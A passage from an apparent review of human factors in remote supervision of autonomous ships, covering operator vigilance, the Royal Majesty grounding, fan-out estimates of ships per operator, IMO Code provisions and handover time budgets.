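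To measure situational awareness, researchers often use Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask operators how many ships are close, how deep the water is and what will happen at the next turn. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. This is more informative than asking operators to rate their own awareness, because people who have not noticed a ship do not know they have missed it. However, the method cannot be used on a real ship, and participants who have been through one freeze can prepare for the next. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload* (2023), Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues point out that such preparation makes awareness look better than it would be in practice.

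A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity. The operator does a small extra job, such as responding to a tone, and slower or less accurate responses suggest that the main task is using more attention. However, the extra job adds to the operator's workload. It may also relieve boredom, so the test could miss the underload it was meant to detect.

Body-worn sensors can record throughout a watch without interrupting the operator, but they are not always reliable. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) tested several on 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six in real trains. Heart rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats) and breathing rate changed as expected with mental fatigue in both settings. Skin conductance, blink duration and brain activity recorded by electroencephalography (EEG) showed no clear pattern. The samples are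 small, and fatigue is not the same as workload, but a train driver's long, monotonous shift resembles a remote operator's watch more closely than most laboratory tasks do.

Research on remote ship operators has relied a good deal on EEG. In *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, Kari, Gausdal and Steinert ran nine experiments on how rising mental workload affects the stress of operators ashore. *Exploring EEG Based Stress in Remote Ship Operations* uses machine learning to predict operators' perceived workload and stress, so that instructors can adapt training to each person.

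Models that make such predictions must be trained on a true value for workload, and researchers do not agree on which value to use. The EEG model is trained on the workload operators perceive, so it has the same weaknesses as self-rating. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), participants wore heart, motion, muscle and eye sensors while supervising a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, and a computer model of the tasks provided the "true" workload. Such a model gives two people the same value for the same tasks, even if one of them is struggling. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) instead uses bodily signals, including blink rate, facial temperature and skin conductance, as the true values for its workload model.

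### What the ship studies found

The sea-simulator experiment by Müller-Plath and colleagues is the best-controlled of the ship studies. Sixteen students in Berlin, none with a boat licence, took a simulated 75-metre coastal vessel along two routes through a Danish fjord. Each student steered one route by hand and watched an autopilot follow the other. Half the students had a light load of extra tasks, signalled by sounds, and the other half had a heavy load that included remembering a four-digit number for a minute. The researchers paused the simulator three times on each route to ask SAGAT questions.

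Awareness was lower with the autopilot (p = 0.0008) and lower under the heavy load (p = 0.019). The two effects added up, so awareness was worst when participants had both the autopilot and the heavy load. The researchers found no sign that automation made up for a heavy load by freeing attention, as they had thought it might. Participants on autopilot were better at naming the buildings on shore, a control question with no bearing on navigation. They were still looking around, but they paid less attention to the ship's progress. They were also worse at saying how many vessels were close, which matters more for safety.

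The largest effect was on predicting what would happen next, but the two questions about the future asked only how far away the next waypoint was and how the course would change there. People need to know this when steering by hand but can manage without it when watching an autopilot. The experiment therefore shows that people stop keeping track of what the autopilot handles for them, but not that they become worse at foreseeing a collision. The effect of workload on prediction was also only just significant (p = 0.048, in a one-sided test). Each route took less than half an hour, so awareness fell well before the kind of boredom people feel on a night watch could set in.

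In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues studied a task closer to the work of a ROC, but with only three participants, all from their own research institute. Each participant monitored a simulated 16.5-metre vessel as it sailed automatically between waypoints. Then the screen showing the view ahead went blank, and the participant had to steer by hand using the remaining displays. The researchers changed SAGAT considerably by stopping the simulation at planned points and interviewing participants about what they were thinking, without scoring the answers.

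Eye tracking showed large differences between the three participants. In the first part of the run, one spent 92% of the time looking at the view ahead, another 72% and the third 30%. A designer who planned displays for an average operator would miss these differences. After the first failure, all three spent a larger share of their time looking at the chart; for one, it rose from 34% to 52%. This suggests that operators can learn from a single failure not to depend on one screen, though three people are too few to establish it. Gaze data also show only where people looked, not what they understood.

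The MUNIN trials provide evidence of overload in a control room. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, put four master mariners and an engineer through five scenarios in a prototype control centre, where each operator's workstation covered six ships. The scenarios included engine faults, heavy weather and another ship that broke the collision regulations. Video showed one operator missing an alarm because of tunnel vision and distraction from doing several tasks at once. Participants said they would probably have missed alarms that made no sound, and one reported having no "sense of the urgency" as events sped up. The researchers did not measure workload, and some of the problems came from the prototype, which raised certain alarms too late. The participants were also new to the job, with only about three hours of preparation.

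Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, found both underload and overload in the same kind of work. They observed and interviewed 44 professionals, 27 from navigation and 17 from engineering or other technical roles, on Nordic ferries and in ROCs and other centres ashore. The crossings take 10 to 30 minutes along the same route, and participants often said that supervising them from shore risked boredom and mind wandering. Yet one ROC had up to 13 screens at a workstation, and engineers on one hybrid ferry described blackouts that set off hundreds of alarms at once. On another, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. Operators who learn to expect so many false alarms will reasonably become slower to act on them.

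These findings are opinions and observations, partly about jobs that do not exist yet, and both researchers work for ABB, which sells ship automation. The study is still valuable because it covers engineers, whom most research on remote operation leaves out. Its participants also worked on real ships, and their complaints about alarms concern equipment already in use.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

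None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens when automation fails silently and nobody notices for a day. This happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995 while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

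According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's heading and speed without accounting for wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the bridge console. The autopilot could not detect the change and steered by the estimated position. For more than 34 hours, wind and sea carried the ship west of its track while the radar map showed it on course.

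The officers plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the position from the same GPS receiver, so the plot always agreed with the map. An automatic alarm that should have detected bad position data also failed, because it compared the receiver's estimate with one that the autopilot had calculated from the same heading and speed. A separate radio-navigation receiver was working and would have revealed the error, but nobody properly compared its position with the GPS position. The depth alarm, which might have given up to 40 minutes' warning, was set to zero, as in port.

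On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on radar where the entrance buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have been, but it was a different buoy. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master that it had been sighted. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also did nothing when lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then pale water ahead.

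The National Transportation Safety Board found that automation had reduced the watch officer to passive monitoring. It ruled out fatigue, as the second officer had slept for about seven hours and then taken a two-hour nap. The system's three and a half years of reliability explain the missed failure better than the vigilance decrement does, because the watch changed every four hours. A fresh officer took charge eight times between the failure and the grounding, and each accepted the same false information. The investigators cite a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, in which people who were busy with other tasks caught only about a third of the failures of a consistently reliable system. They caught about four in five when the reliability varied.

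A remote operator could be in a worse position than the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, which had two lookouts who saw the lights and the pale water with their own eyes. A ROC has no such lookouts, so its designers have to make sure that at least some of the clues on the operator's screens are independent of each other.

### Keeping an operator attentive

Paragraph II/14.3 of IMO's Code calls for "operational attentiveness" and makes it a matter of how the owner designs the watchkeeping duties as well as of the operator's discipline. The Code covers fatigue separately, stating that safe manning should provide enough hours of rest. An owner can therefore meet every rule on rest and still have an inattentive operator, as the *Royal Majesty* shows. The Code gives no test for attentiveness, but paragraph II/9.12.2 calls for remote operators to take part in validating systems in realistic scenarios.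 A flag state could ask for one of those trials to last a full watch, with a position error that triggers no alarm introduced near the end, and record how long the operator takes to find it.

The simplest remedy is to give the operator something to do at intervals. Mackworth found that even a telephone call in the middle of a watch improved detection for a while. In a 1996 experiment with a simulated flight task, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy found that participants were better at noticing automation failures after they had controlled the automated task manually for ten minutes. On a MASS, the operator might steer for a short time in open water, which would also exercise skills that otherwise fade.

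The task has to concern the ship's safety and draw on an independent source. Paperwork for another ship would keep an operator awake but not attentive to this one, and the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* took up time without checking anything. A remote operator could instead measure the radar distance to a charted headland and compare it with the satellite position, or predict where the nearest ship will be in ten minutes and then check the prediction. Too many such tasks would defeat their purpose. In the 1993 experiment, participants who only monitored caught nearly all the failures, while those with other work missed most of them.

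Good laboratory evidence supports shorter watches and rotation. Mackworth's participants kept up their initial performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. European aviation security rules normally limit X-ray baggage screeners to about 20 minutes at a time, whereas the traditional ship's watch lasts four hours. None of the four ship studies compared watches of different lengths, so the right length for a ROC is unknown. Very short spells mean more handovers, and at each one the incoming operator has to build up a picture of the situation and may inherit a mistaken one. Two operators who swap between active monitoring and other work in the same room would probably lose less of that picture than two who replace each other entirely, but the owner would have to pay for both.

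The most ambitious remedy is adaptive automation, which would take over tasks from an overloaded operator and hand some back to a bored one. The closest experimental evidence comes from land robots. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze-like arena, either driving it themselves or letting it find its own way. At times, sensor noise hampered the robot or a puzzle distracted the operator.

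| Who could switch between manual and autonomous driving | NASA-TLX score | Time to solve the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 43.6 | 40.0 seconds |
| Operator or system | 33.2 | 34.5 seconds |
| System only | 28.9 | 33.2 seconds |

The puzzles took 34 seconds when operators had no robot to look after, so letting the system switch removed the extra delay entirely. The comparison favours the system, though, because the same people had done the operator-only trials seven months earlier, and Chiou and colleagues accept that practice may explain part of the improvement. Their system also responded to the robot's progress, not to the operator's state. When the researchers moved to a real robot, the operator and the system sometimes competed for control.

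The low score in the last row is not clearly an advantage on a ship. Operators found the work easiest when they no longer had to decide who should drive, but an operator who has stopped thinking about that may be less ready to step in. Frizell and Weir's objection that the person may get control back later and in a worse situation also applies to a system that takes over at the busiest moment. Some of these switches would be mistakes, because the sensors work only moderately well even for train drivers.

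At present it would be safer to use the sensors to inform a person. The MUNIN control centre had a supervisor whose job included moving work between operators. A supervisor who sees that an operator is flagging can talk to them, send them for a break or call in a colleague, without changing what the ship is doing.

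## How many ships one operator can supervise

Assigning an operator more ships is one way to keep them occupied. Owners also have a financial reason to do this, because a ROC with one operator per ship moves the watch ashore without reducing the number of people on it. How many ships one person can safely supervise depends on how often each ship needs help, how long the help takes and how often several ships need it at once.

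### The fan-out estimate

In robotics, fan-out is the number of machines that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore it to acceptable performance.

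A ship would go through a cycle of length NT + IT and need the operator for IT of it. It would therefore take up a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time. The number of ships that would fill all of that time is the inverse of this fraction:

ships per operator = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

If a ship can run for 30 minutes without attention and then needs five minutes of it, one operator can supervise 30 / 5 + 1 = 7 ships. While the operator deals with one ship, the other six are at different points in their 30 minutes.

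This works only if each ship needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Seven ships at five minutes each also fill the whole 35-minute cycle, leaving no time for anything else. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance became significantly worse when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four ships would keep the operator busy 57% of the time and five would take 71%, so a 70% limit alone reduces the maximum from seven ships to four.

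Both times depend on more than the ship itself. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but also delays the work. Neglect time shortens when the surroundings are difficult, or when operators distrust the automation and step in sooner than they need to. If it falls from 30 minutes in the open ocean to three in a busy strait, and interaction still takes five minutes, one operator can supervise 1.6 ships, which in practice means one.

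The interaction time grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which machine to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. Choosing and understanding take longer with seven machines than with one, but planning for each machine takes about as long. They think the need to understand each new situation is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If having seven ships raised the interaction time from five minutes to ten, the formula would give a fan-out of only four.

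Software could save some of this time by choosing which ship the operator looks at next, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich compare the problem to a security guard's screens. A system that shows each camera in turn can miss a fast intruder, while one that shows the camera with the most movement will keep showing trees on a windy night. Similarly, a ROC that always showed the ship with the most alerts could keep showing one with a faulty sensor.

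### Adding the time ships spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell add a waiting time (WT) to the formula, because a vehicle that needs help does not always get it immediately:

ships per operator = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A ship may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost track of it and does not realise it needs attention. If these waits total 10 minutes in the example, the estimate falls from seven ships to 30 / (5 + 10) + 1 = 3.

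Cummings and Mitchell intend this as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control. The formula counts waiting time as if the operator were busy, but an operator with three ships is actually busy for only 15 minutes in every 45. The waiting time also depends on the number of ships, so a figure from a trial with three is a poor guide to the figure for seven. The formula is therefore more useful for checking a proposed number than for finding one. An owner who wants to give each operator four ships could run a trial with four, measure the waits and see whether the formula still gives a limit of at least four.

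The experiment behind the formula had 12 participants, most of them serving or trainee military officers. Each completed one easier and one harder half-hour session supervising four simulated drones that had to strike targets on schedule. The researchers attributed a wait to lost awareness if a drone needed help while the operator was doing nothing. Such waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including all the waits reduced the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped.

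The smallest fall came with the most automation, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators did worse with a version that predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of their four drones and did not control them effectively. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The finding that lost awareness caused most of the waiting is more convincing because it appeared in both sessions. It also fits the 1993 experiment in which people with other work to do missed most of the failures of a reliable automatic system. Supervising more ships may relieve an operator's boredom but also make silent errors harder to notice.

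Waiting matters more for a ship than for most robots, since it can use up the time available for a response. In the earlier example of a night passage, the navigation system could keep the ship safe for 15 minutes and the operator needed two minutes to respond. Suppose that several such ships raise an alert together and each takes five minutes to deal with. The third ship would get a response after 12 minutes, which is in time, but the fourth would get one only after 17 minutes. The deadline for fire in that example was only five minutes, so even the second ship would get a response too late unless the operator could break off from the first.

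An average neglect time conceals this problem. A ship that seldom needs help may need it very quickly when it does.

### When several ships need help together

The risk of simultaneous demands rises much faster than the number of ships. Suppose that each ship needs attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. For n ships, the chance that two or more need it at a given moment is

1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹,

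where the two subtracted terms are the chances that no ship needs attention and that exactly one does. With three ships the result is about 0.7%, or ten minutes a day. With ten ships it is 8.6%, or about two hours a day. The number of ships has roughly tripled, but the overlap is 12 times as long because ten ships form 45 possible pairs and three ships only three.

The ships in the fan-out example are more demanding, as each needs attention for five minutes in every 35, or 14% of the time. At that rate, two or more of three ships would need help at the same time 5.5% of the time, and two or more of seven 26% of the time. The answer of seven assumes that ships need help one at a time, so the operator would often be unable to keep to that schedule.

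Real ships are not independent. Two ships on the same route meet the same fog and fishing fleet. Ships that share a satellite service lose it together, and ships with the same navigation software may make the same error. A power failure in the ROC affects every ship it operates. The table shows the effect of adding a shared cause, assumed for illustration to affect all the ships at once 1% of the time. Each ship still needs attention 5% of the time in total.

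| Ships needing attention at once | Independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| All 3 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| At least 2 of 10 | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| All 10 | Practically never | 1.0% |

With three ships, the shared cause doubles the overlap. With ten, it makes overlap slightly less frequent, because more of the demands fall in the same hours, but those hours are far worse. Three independent ships would all be in difficulty at once for about one hour a year, and the shared cause raises this to about 88 hours. The independent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many operators a ROC needs on its worst night.

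Shared causes also make the obvious remedy, passing a ship to a colleague, less effective. If a second operator has three independent ships of the same kind, then 86% of the time none of them needs attention, so the colleague can usually help. But in a storm that affects all six ships, both operators are busy. An owner could give each operator ships on different routes to avoid shared weather, but the operator would then have to keep several unrelated stretches of water in mind, and the ships would still depend on the same ROC.

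### What the Code requires instead of a ratio

IMO's Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Under paragraph II/5.9.4, a ROC that operates several MASS should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each one and a master plan that covers watchkeeping and other tasks for all of them. Every flag state that issued one of the manning documents has to approve the plan. If the ships fly different flags, the most cautious flag state in effect decides how many ships an operator may supervise.

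The manning decision should account for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, so a light workload on an average night is not enough to justify a plan. Each ship's manning document could be adequate for that ship, but the documents could all rely on the same person, and only the master plan would show that they do.

Under paragraph II/6.4.2, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment when a change alters the concept of operations. IMO gives the example of a ROC whose operators are approved to control one ship. If a second ship is added, it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind that approval. This wording leaves much to the flag state's discretion. A sensible flag state would also review later additions, because a tenth ship adds nine possible clashes between ships' demands on the operator, compared with one for the second ship.

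Under paragraph II/13.4.2, a task station that shows alerts for several ships should be able to organise them by ship and delegate the alerts of selected ships to another station. Under paragraph II/13.4.4, abnormal situations that concern more than one ship should count as alarms, the class of alert that calls for immediate attention and action. This is reasonable because a single cause can affect several ships at once. A weak data link might merit only a warning on one ship, but the operator could struggle to cope if it affected three.

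Delegation helps only if the other station is staffed. The Code also says that when a ship's emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of that ship until the emergency is over. Someone else must then look after the remaining ships, and the master plan is the natural place to name that person.

A single limit on the number of ships per operator would be too strict for the open ocean or too lax for a strait, though it would be easier to enforce and would prevent owners from seeking out a flag state with lenient rules. The master plan could instead set a limit for each voyage phase, for example four ships in open water, two near the coast and one in port, and require the owner to stagger arrivals so that no operator exceeds these limits.

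### Ratios in use and ratios still planned

The clearest figures come from Massterly, which runs autonomous ships from a remote operations centre (ROC) in Horten, Norway. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, in July 2025 the company's Chief-to-Shore project received approval to operate one vessel from shore, and in October 2025 it received approval for two vessels per operator. In February 2026 it began a trial with three: *Yara Birkeland* and two electric cargo vessels, *Marit* and *Therese*, owned by the Norwegian grocery company ASKO.

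However, these figures are for an engineer. Kongsberg Maritime, which launched the project with the shipping group Wilhelmsen, describes it as moving the role of chief engineer ashore. The chief engineer monitors and controls the three vessels' power management, ballast water and deck machinery. All three still had bridge crews during the first three-ship shift. The technician in the ROC said that talking to those crews made the arrangement work, but an operator of uncrewed ships would have nobody on board to talk to. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how many ships one person can navigate.

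The reduction in crew so far is also modest. Kongsberg reports that the crew of *Yara Birkeland* fell from five to three and was due to fall to two when the technician moved ashore. It also says that Massterly's chief operating officer, who manages operations and crewing, has three vessels to oversee, but this does not necessarily mean keeping a watch on them.

Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that the research institute SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime want one bridge crew ashore to oversee several ships. In normal operation, the screens would show only the most critical information about each ship. If a ship ran into difficulty, the system would alert the crew and rearrange the screens to show that ship in detail. If several ships ran into difficulty at once, another crew would take over responsibility. This could fail if the second crew's ships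 had the same trouble. In July 2026, *Marit* still sailed with two people on board while awaiting final approval to cross the Oslofjord without a crew.

Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, already operates several uncrewed vessels at once. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), one of its executives, writes that a small team ashore can oversee multiple vessels on coastal surveillance in the Middle East, but gives neither the size of the team nor the number of vessels, so the number of vessels per operator can't be calculated. CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) reports that the company is also due to test autonomous and remote operations in Singapore's port waters. Traffic there would strain an operator more than an empty sea would.

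| Arrangement | Ships | Work done ashore | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massterly | 2 per operator | Chief engineer's duties | Approved October 2025 |
| Massterly | 3 per operator | Chief engineer's duties | On trial from February 2026 |
| SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime | Several per bridge crew | Navigation | Ambition |
| Ocean Infinity | Several per small team | Surveillance vessels: monitoring and intervention | In use, according to the company |
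| MUNIN | 6 per workstation | Navigation and engine supervision | Simulated prototype |

A company could truthfully say that one shore crew supervises six ships, but if the crew has three people, that is two ships per operator. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, thinks one operator will probably oversee several ships on long ocean passages. Neglect times should be longest on those passages, but the vessels in Massterly's trial work near the coast.

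### Evidence from outside the companies

In vessel traffic services, people ashore already watch many ships at once in busy waters, much as air traffic controllers watch aircraft. *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is a poor precedent for remote operation. Traffic operators monitor and supervise ships, but each ship's master remains responsible for its safe navigation. A remote operator takes on much of that responsibility and also has to follow small pleasure boats, which traffic services do not have to monitor.

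Høstmark and colleagues describe research on one operator supervising several ships as limited. They asked eight experienced navigators, four of whom worked in traffic services, to supervise three simulated cargo ships on the 5.3-nautical-mile crossing between Moss and Horten. The scenario lasted about 12 minutes, and participants wore eye-tracking glasses. Most of the six participants with usable eye-tracking data spent over two-thirds of their time looking at the map. When a pleasure boat came into conflict with one of the ships, they shifted their attention towards the onboard video, and five of the six focused closely on the two vessels involved.

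That is a natural way to deal with one dangerous encounter, but it leaves the other ships unwatched. Less than a minute after this encounter in the scenario, another of the three ships failed to slow down and hit the dock at 10 knots. The ships' movements were a recording, so the participants could not have prevented the collision, and their gaze does not show how many would have prevented it if they had been in control. Høstmark and colleagues call for more work on tunnel vision when one person controls several ships. The study is only partly independent, because two of its four authors work for Kongsberg Maritime. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, a university experiment with 32 participants, compares supervising one vessel with supervising three, but after at most half an hour of monitoring.

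*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can manage. The robots' ability sets an upper limit, and people fall further below it the less accurately they judge what the robots can do. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, attributes the overestimates partly to variables that mix the robot's capability with the person's behaviour. Neglect time, for example, depends both on how long a ship can manage alone and on how long the operator is willing to leave it.

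Owners should measure how often ships need help separately from how long they wait for it. Massterly's alert logs could show how often each ship needed help and how often two needed it within the same few minutes. A log of the operator's actions would show how long each ship waited. With both logs, a flag state could judge whether three ships per engineer is reasonable, but it would need a separate trial before allowing the same ratio for navigation.

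## When the automation passes a situation to the operator

When an operator turns to a ship that needs help, they still have to understand a situation they have not been following and act while the ship keeps moving. A handover at least begins with an alert, whereas in a takeover the operator has to notice the problem themselves.

### A time budget for a handover

Suppose a small container ship is making 10 knots along a coast at night. Another ship, also making 10 knots, comes out from behind an island 2 nautical miles away on a nearly opposite course. The ships are closing at 20 knots, so they will meet in six minutes unless one of them turns or slows down. The remote operator is awake in the ROC but busy at a desk across the room.

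To detect the danger, the navigation system has to follow the other ship for a while, because a single radar echo is not enough to work out its course and speed. Once the system establishes that the encounter needs a person, it sends an alert over the data link, and the operator has to notice it and walk to the control station. There the operator finds out which ship needs help, what is around it and what the automation has already done. Before deciding on a manoeuvre, such as a turn to starboard, the operator checks that it does not lead into shallow water or towards a third ship. The operator then gives the command, and the ship takes time to turn and move clear.

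The times in this table are assumptions for illustration.

| Step | Time taken | Time left before the ships would have met |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 s | 5 min 30 s |
| Alert | 10 s | 5 min 20 s |
| Reaching the station | 20 s | 5 min |
| Regaining awareness | 60 s | 4 min |
| Deciding | 30 s | 3 min 30 s |
| Acting | 10 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Ship's response | 3 min | 20 s |

The handover succeeds with 20 seconds to spare. The ship takes three of the six minutes to respond, and the operator cannot shorten that time. At 10 knots the ship covers half a nautical mile in three minutes, roughly the distance it needs to turn and open a reasonable gap. A large tanker would need far more. The operator must respond within two and a half minutes of the alert, and the five steps take two minutes and ten seconds, so a short telephone call at the wrong moment would use up the remaining time.

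Earlier detection helps more than faster operators do. At this closing speed, each extra nautical mile of warning adds three minutes, which is longer than all the operator's steps take together. But the earlier the system raises an alert, the further ahead it has to predict what the other ship will do, and the more often it will be wrong. Frequent false alarms slow operators down, which would cancel part of the time gained.

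### When there is no alert

If the system misjudges the encounter and raises no alert, an operator already at the station does not have to walk there but does have to notice the other ship. The last four steps take 4 minutes 40 seconds, which leaves 80 seconds to notice it. An operator who checks this ship every two minutes might look just before the other ship appears and then notice it 40 seconds too late.

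The operator also has to judge whether anything is wrong. If the ship has not yet turned, the automation may have missed the danger or may be about to act. Waiting briefly to find out is reasonable, but it uses some of the same 80 seconds.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares's *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes two ways of supervising a ship from shore. A backup operator evaluates information from the system and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator stands by until the system requests help. Passive operators can respond to these requests but are poorly placed to take over without one, so a ROC staffed only with them has little protection against errors the system does not report.

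Being ashore makes it harder to notice a problem. Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and so depend more on the technology. The display they check may rely on the same sensors that caused the error. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* found in a simulator trial with six participants that the limits of human perception could cause problems even when designers assumed every technical component was reliable.

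Some operators already do this kind of work. *From captain to button-presser* reports interviews with five operators of ferries recently fitted with automated navigation. The operators described pressing a button to start the automation and stepping in to stop it when something went wrong. They also reported boredom and a loss of skill. Five people cannot represent the industry, but they worked on real ferries, unlike the participants in most takeover research.

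### How long a called master needs

On an ordinary ship, the master is often asleep or doing paperwork when the officer of the watch calls for help. To the master, the ship has been running itself until then. Wróbel and colleagues used this resemblance to an autonomous ship to estimate how long its crew would need to take control. They surveyed 47 master mariners, 38 of whom had answered emergency calls to the bridge, on average about 11 times in their careers.

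The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. For routine calls the average was 6.1 minutes. More experienced masters did not report shorter times (correlation −0.007).

If 2.9 minutes replaced the 80 seconds budgeted above for reaching the station and regaining awareness, the whole sequence would take 7 minutes 14 seconds, which is too long for a six-minute encounter. The system would have to start tracking the other ship at about 2.4 nautical miles instead of 2. A design based on the average master would still give slower ones too little time. The longest emergency time that any master gave was 10 minutes, which would require tracking from nearly 5 nautical miles.

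Wróbel and colleagues also asked masters about particular calls. The masters remembered taking 3.2 minutes to respond in their most recent emergency, with 10.3 minutes available, and 3.1 minutes in their most stressful one, with 8.1 available. They were hardly faster when they had less time, probably because they learned how urgent the situation was only when they reached the bridge. This is an argument for including the remaining time in the alert.

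The masters found the officer's explanation effective in 27 of the 37 most stressful cases. They found the bridge's alarms and messages effective in only 18 and no help at all in 11. An officer can explain what has already been tried and what seems odd, which a standard alarm cannot do. During a handover from automation, there may be nobody to give that explanation.

A designer who asked masters only why officers call them to the bridge might overlook a situation such as fire and not plan a handover for it. None of the masters mentioned fire when asked that question, but some named it when asked about their most stressful call.

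The survey has weaknesses, since the masters were recalling events, some perhaps from years earlier, and only 37 answered every question. Their times also include getting to the bridge, so they are probably too long for an operator already at a control station. For that case, *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. The survey and these experiments together give a range from under half a minute to several minutes, depending mostly on where the person is and how much they already know.

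### Twenty seconds or sixty

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, by Erik Veitch and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), reports the most systematic experiment on handovers and takeovers at sea. Each of the 32 participants supervised simulated autonomous ferries from a control room ashore and dealt first with a handover, then with a takeover. The researchers varied five factors, each with two settings.

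| Factor | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or video game players | Both had useful skills; neither group did better |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but performance only slightly |
| Vessels supervised | 1 or 3 | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse without it |

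The results for gamers suggest that people can gain some of the skills needed to supervise ships from a screen without going to sea. They do not show that a gamer could replace a navigator, because the participants dealt with only two short events in a simulator. A remote operator also has to talk to ports and other ships, apply the collision regulations in unclear cases and handle damage to the ship.

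Monitoring for half an hour did little harm compared with five minutes, but a watch at sea lasts four hours, so the small effect may not hold for a full watch.

Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, and the study had 32 participants. If each participant had a different combination, every comparison in the table is between two groups of 16. That is reasonable for detecting a large effect of one factor but weak for detecting how factors interact. An earlier version of the paper, from 2023, reported that gamers did better depending on the number of vessels or decision support, and that the effect of monitoring time depended on time pressure. The published abstract does not repeat these findings. Both versions report that performance depended directly on the number of vessels, the time available and decision support, so these results deserve the most confidence.

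Another limitation is that everyone did the handover first. By the time of the takeover, they had practised once and had good reason to expect more trouble, whereas a real operator may see nothing go wrong for weeks before a silent error. The experiment therefore probably makes takeovers look easier than they are. Veitch (2023) published the raw data, including performance and reaction times, so other researchers can check how large the effects were.

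In the time budget above, an operator already at the station needs 100 seconds to understand, decide and act, but the experiment's windows were only 20 and 60 seconds. Ships closing at 20 knots come about 200 metres nearer to each other in 20 seconds and about 600 metres nearer in 60. Windows this short are realistic for a ferry near a dock, but in open water a system that left the operator 20 seconds would have raised its alert far too late.

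### Stepping in only when the system is wrong

Fast intervention is useful only if the operator intervenes in the right cases. When the automation alerts the operator and proposes a manoeuvre, the proposal may be good, in which case the operator should not intervene.

Researchers in Norway developed a simulator method for testing this and tried it with seven deck officers. Each officer was in charge of an 80-metre container ship in eight scenarios taken from real traffic around a ferry crossing in Storfjorden, a fjord in the north-west of the country. When the system detected a difficult encounter, it alerted the officer, who came onto the bridge and saw the planned manoeuvre on a chart. The ship would begin the manoeuvre one to two minutes after the alert unless the officer intervened. Experts had independently assessed each scenario and judged that the system's plan needed correcting in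 half of them.

The researchers scored the officers on two measures:

sensitivity = timely interventions / cases that needed an intervention

specificity = cases correctly left alone / cases that needed no intervention

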